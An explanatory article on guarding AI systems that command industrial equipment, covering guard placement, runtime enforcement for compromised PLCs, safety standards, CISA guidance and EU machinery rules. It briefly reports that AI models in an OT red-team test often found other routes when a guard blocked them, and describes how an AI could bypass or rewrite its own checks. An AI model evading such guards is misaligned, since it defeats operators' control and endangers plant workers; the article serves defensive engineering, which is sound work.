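CISA and its partner agencies recommend sending data out of the plant network to the AI system, or passing it through a broker, so that the AI system has no permanent access to the plant. If the AI system only gives advice, this can remove its direct write routes. An AI system that controls equipment needs one route in, and the guard belongs on that route. The agencies also recommend that logs record the AI system under its own identity, separate from ordinary users and machines, which helps investigators trace commands back to it.

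According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, a local setting blocked a remote motor start in one laboratory run, but the AI models often found another route when something stopped them.

A simple test for bypasses is to stop the guard and send harmless commands from the AI system's account. If any equipment moves, the commands have a route around the guard. During normal operation, the PLC can count the commands it receives and compare the total with the number the guard released. If the PLC counts 212 and the guard released 209, three commands came from somewhere else.

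### Five places for a guard

An engineer can put the check at several points along the intended route. The response times below are typical values.

| Position | State available to the guard | Response time | Still works if | Fails if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the AI software | Readings that the software has fetched | Milliseconds, but on older data | The model picks a bad command | Someone, or the AI system itself, alters the software |
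| Gateway | Copies of data from many machines, recipes and schedules | Milliseconds | An intruder controls the AI software | Commands can reach the PLC another way |
| PLC program | The PLC's own values | One scan | An intruder controls the AI software and the gateway | Someone changes the PLC program |
| Between PLC and plant | Signals to and from the equipment | Within one scan | An intruder controls the PLC | The sensors report false values |
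| Separate safety controller or hard-wired circuit | A few sensors of its own | Milliseconds | All the computers above it fail | Its own sensor or switch fails, or someone reprograms it |

A check inside the AI software is the easiest to build and catches ordinary mistakes. It offers little protection if the AI system can write and run code on the same computer, because that code can send commands to the PLC without going through the check. A gateway on a separate computer prevents this as long as only the gateway has the password or key for writing to the PLC. XAIR, the guard that checks commands against a central store of plant data, is a gateway of this kind.

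Guards nearer the equipment survive more failures but have less information. A float switch wired into the heater's power supply works even when every computer has crashed, but it can't check whether the recipe calls for heat. The PLC has the machine's state and can check it in the same scan that acts on a command, but it may hold only a copy of the recipe. It therefore makes sense to check recipes and schedules at the gateway, put the tank's transition table in the PLC, and use a separate circuit to guard against the few most dangerous conditions.

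A separate safety controller is independent only if nobody can reprogram it over the network. In 2017, malware called Triton reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers had a key switch that could block program changes, but it was set to allow them.

### A guard for a compromised PLC

In *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu built guards that sit between a PLC and the plant. They assume that malware already runs in one or more PLCs. The malware can drop or forge commands, alter readings inside the PLC, send false messages to other PLCs and cooperate with malware there. The guard runs on separate hardware without internet or USB access, and nobody can change its rules while it runs. They also assume that the sensors send true readings.

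Lanotte and colleagues argue that the guard is easier to protect than the PLC because it has a much smaller job. The PLC runs the whole process and needs connections and upgrades, while the guard only enforces a few rules based on the physics of the plant. This argument is convincing as long as the plant stays the same, but a new pump changes the physics, so the guard may need upgrades too.

A rule in their language describes which sequences of events may occur over one or more scans. The events are sensor readings, commands, messages between PLCs, the passing of a time step, and the end of a scan. Ready-made patterns cover common cases. CBE[m,n](a, b) means that if event a occurs, event b must occur at least once between scan m and scan n, counting the current scan as 1. CBA[m,n](a, b) means that b must not occur in any of those scans. For the mixing tank, let h be a level reading of 86%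 or more. Two rules then prevent an overflow at the faster inflow:

CBE[1,1](h, close inlet) and CBA[1,1](h, open inlet)

Software translates the rules into an edit automaton, which follows three instructions at each point in the scan:

1. If the rules permit the PLC's next action, pass it on.
2. If they don't, drop it.
3. If the PLC tries to end the scan while the rules still require an action, insert that action first.

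If the reading is 87% and a compromised PLC sends "open inlet" and then ends its scan, the guard drops "open inlet", inserts "close inlet" and lets the scan end. When several actions would satisfy the rules, the implementation picks one by a fixed priority order, so the engineer has to choose that order carefully.

To enforce two rules at once, the automaton tracks its position in both, which multiplies the number of states. The time needed to build it grows in proportion to

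|P| · mᵏ⁺¹

where |P| is the number of different events, m is the size of the combined rule and k is the number of times it joins rules with "and". With 10 events and a size of 50, the formula gives 25,000 for one "and" and 62.5 million for three. A guard with many interacting rules can therefore become expensive to build, even if each rule is short.

Lanotte and colleagues tested the guards on a simplified model of Secure Water Treatment, a scaled-down version of an industrial plant. Two pumps fill the first tank. A valve lets water through a filter into the second tank, and a third tank stores water for cleaning the filter. Each tank has its own PLC. The researchers simulated the water but ran the PLC programs on three Raspberry Pi computers and the guards on three FPGAs, which are chips with configurable circuits.

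| Attack | Goal | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| PLC 1 drops commands to close the valve | Overflow tank 2 | Guard 1 inserts the closing command |
| PLC 2 lowers its level reading by 30 | Overflow tank 2 | Guard 2 inserts the request to close the valve |
| PLC 1 opens and closes the valve rapidly | Wear out the valve | Guard 1 blocks rapid reversals |
| PLC 2 sends rapid requests to open and close it | Wear out the valve | Guard 1 blocks rapid reversals |
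| PLC 3 starts its pump with tank 3 empty | Damage the pump | Guard 3 drops the starting command |

The first attack initially made tank 2 overflow because guard 1 had a rule that switched off the pumps when tank 1 was full, but no rule about the valve. Lanotte and colleagues added a rule that PLC 1 must carry out every request to close the valve in the same scan. This stopped the first attack but not the second, in which PLC 2 had a false level reading and never sent a request. Tank 2 was safe from both attacks only when PLC 2 also had a guard, which could use the true reading.

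An earlier design by McLaughlin, also placed between the PLC and the plant, can drop commands but can't send any of its own. So it could have kept the pump off in the fifth attack, but it couldn't have closed the valve in the first.

The rule against valve wear allows the valve to open or close within a 10-second period, but not both. If tank 2 filled up five seconds after the valve opened, the overflow rule would require closing the valve and the wear rule would forbid it. Lanotte and colleagues used the two rules in separate experiments. An engineer who needed both would have to write an exception, presumably in favour of preventing the overflow.

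The guards hardly slowed the PLCs. They ran at 1 megahertz, while the PLCs completed 100 to 1,000 scans per second. The network links added about 100 microseconds. Rules covering 1,000 scans used 5% of the chip's resources, and rules covering 10,000 scans used 13%. A limit of two resets per hour would have to cover 3.6 million one-millisecond scans, so it would need a simple counter instead.

These results show that a guard can keep a plant within its rules after someone has taken over the PLC. The same would apply if an AI system had rewritten the PLC program. The results are weaker evidence about attacks the designers haven't thought of, since the first set of rules missed an attack the designers had planned themselves. Lanotte and colleagues also warn that noisy measurements could make a guard "correct" a PLC that is working properly. They leave that problem and falsified sensor readings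 to future work.

### Why a software guard is not a certified safety function

To count as a safety function, a guard must do more than block dangerous commands. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, covers the whole chain from the sensor through the logic to the device that acts on the equipment. It sets four safety integrity levels. For functions that have to act at most once a year, level 1 allows between one failure in 100 demands and one in 10, and each higher level is ten times stricter. The standard also requires evidence about how the developers specified, wrote, tested and changed the software.

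IEC 61511 applies these ideas to process plants. It calls for a safety system separate enough from the ordinary control system that a failure in one doesn't disable the other. A plant may credit a protective function in the ordinary control system with reducing a risk by a factor of at most 10, unless it builds that function to the standard's requirements for safety systems.

Suppose, for illustration, that the AI system would switch on the heater in a nearly empty tank once a year, and the factory accepts this once in 5,000 years. The protection then has to reduce the risk by a factor of 5,000. A guard in ordinary software can contribute a factor of 10, which leaves a factor of 500 for a separate safety function. That function may fail at most once in 500 demands, so it needs safety integrity level 2. If the guard and the AI system both rely on the level sensor that caused the wrong command,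 the factory can't count even the factor of 10 for the guard.

Testing alone is a slow way to justify a larger claim. To show with 95% confidence that a guard fails at most once in 500 demands, the factory would need about 1,500 independent tests without a failure, because 0.998¹⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A simulator can run that many in an afternoon, but it tests only the software and can't show whether the real heater switch will stick. The tests also have to resemble the demands the guard will face in the factory, and those demands may change with the next AI model.

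An uncertified guard is still useful because it can prevent most wrong commands and so reduce how often the safety function has to act. If a factory adds an AI system without a good guard, the safety circuit has to act more often, even if the circuit itself is unchanged, and each time there is some chance that it fails.

ISO and IEC have begun to address AI directly. Their technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) distinguishes between AI inside a safety function, AI outside the function that can still affect it, and AI that the designer has separated from the function so that it can't. The report offers guidance but sets no requirements. The two organisations also started work on a follow-up technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. In December 2025, CISA noted that international technical standards for AI were still written mostly for office and business computing.

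### Stops, lost connections and human control

In voluntary guidance first published on 3 December 2025, CISA and its partners advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. They also advise limiting an AI system's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Human approval is therefore a poor substitute for an automatic check when a problem develops within seconds.

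The agencies want every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and they ask operators to set thresholds for doing so. That requires people who can still run the process. They warn that staff who rely on AI may lose manual skills, so a factory that names manual control as its fallback should practise it.

Binding rules on machinery are on their way in Europe. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the older Machinery Directive, and IBF Solutions gives 20 January 2027 as the date from which it applies. Several of its requirements bear directly on a guard:

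- The stop control has priority over the start controls, and nothing may prevent the machine from stopping after a stop command.
- Restarting after a stop takes a deliberate action on a control device. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself only if this creates no hazard.
- Losing or regaining power or a network connection must not create a hazard.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
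- The control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard.

The rule about lost connections also applies when the guard itself fails. Suppose the guard on the mixing tank closes the inlet at 86%, and the guard's computer crashes while the tank is filling at 2 percentage points per second. To detect the crash, the PLC can monitor a counter that the guard keeps raising, and shut the inlet when the counter has not changed for two seconds. But the tank fills by another 4 percentage points during those two seconds, so the guard's normal threshold has to drop to 82%. If the PLC program also contains the rule for closing the inlet, the threshold can stay at 86%.

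Software can be a safety component under the regulation if its maker sells it separately to perform a safety function and its failure would endanger people. A supplier who markets a guard this way takes on legal duties that don't arise for a tool that only improves the AI system's plans. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a third party must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A fixed transition table isn't in that category, but it is less clear whether the wording covers a trained model that no longer changes.

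The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, changed the rules for AI in machinery again. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that most of the AI Act's high-risk provisions no longer apply directly to AI safety components in machinery. The European Commission must instead add the relevant requirements to the machinery regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* adds that manufacturers may rely on standards under the AI Act in the meantime, and that the practical effect depends on what the Commission writes. A company designing a learned guard now can't yet know all the requirements it will have to meet.

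### Updating the state model

A guard can also fail because someone changes the machine and nobody changes the model, as when a technician fits the tank with a pump that delivers 3% per second. The threshold for closing the inlet then has to drop from 86% to

95 − 3 × 4.5 = 81.5%

or the tank will overshoot its limit. The technician may not know that the threshold exists. One engineer should therefore own the state model, and the factory should not close a maintenance job until that engineer has approved a new version or confirmed that the old one still fits. The AI system can help draft the update, but it must not be able to approve or load it, because it would then be writing its own limits.

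CISA and its partners recommend testing AI systems first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic systems outside production, including real hardware connected to a simulation, and only then in production. The same order works for a new version of the state model:

1. Compare the old and new versions, and list every combination of state and command that now gets a different answer. For the six-state table there are at most 42.
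2. Replay recorded commands through both versions and explain each difference.
3. Connect the real PLC and guard to a simulated tank, and include failures such as a jammed valve or a missing reading.
4. Fill the real tank with water, measure the inflow, and send commands that the guard should refuse.

Each step can miss errors that another finds. The comparison doesn't reveal an entry that is wrong in both versions, and the replay covers only past commands. The simulation uses the engineer's figure for the new pump. If the pump actually delivers 3.4% per second, a threshold of 81.5% lets the level reach 96.8%, and only the measurement on the real tank would show this.

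Going back to an earlier version is dangerous after a hardware change. If the new version rejects too many commands during a night shift, someone may reload the old one, which closes the inlet too late for the new pump. Each version should list the hardware it was written for, and the guard should reject a version that doesn't match. Until an engineer arrives, the factory could use a standby version that allows only slow filling.

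The EU regulation requires machines to identify the software they need to operate safely and to record changes to it. The log of safety software versions must stay available for five years after each upload, but only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies with the regulation. A factory should therefore keep its own record if it wants to know after an accident which rules the guard was applying.

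A factory that connects an AI system to an existing machine can take on the legal duties of a manufacturer. This happens if the change is a substantial modification under the regulation, which means that the manufacturer did not foresee it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires, for example, new protective devices that alter the safety control system.

The guard could also measure the inflow during every fill and lower its threshold if the tank fills faster than expected, which would catch a new pump that nobody reported. Measurements should not raise the threshold, because a faulty or falsified level sensor that made the tank seem to fill slowly would then lead the guard to close the inlet too late.
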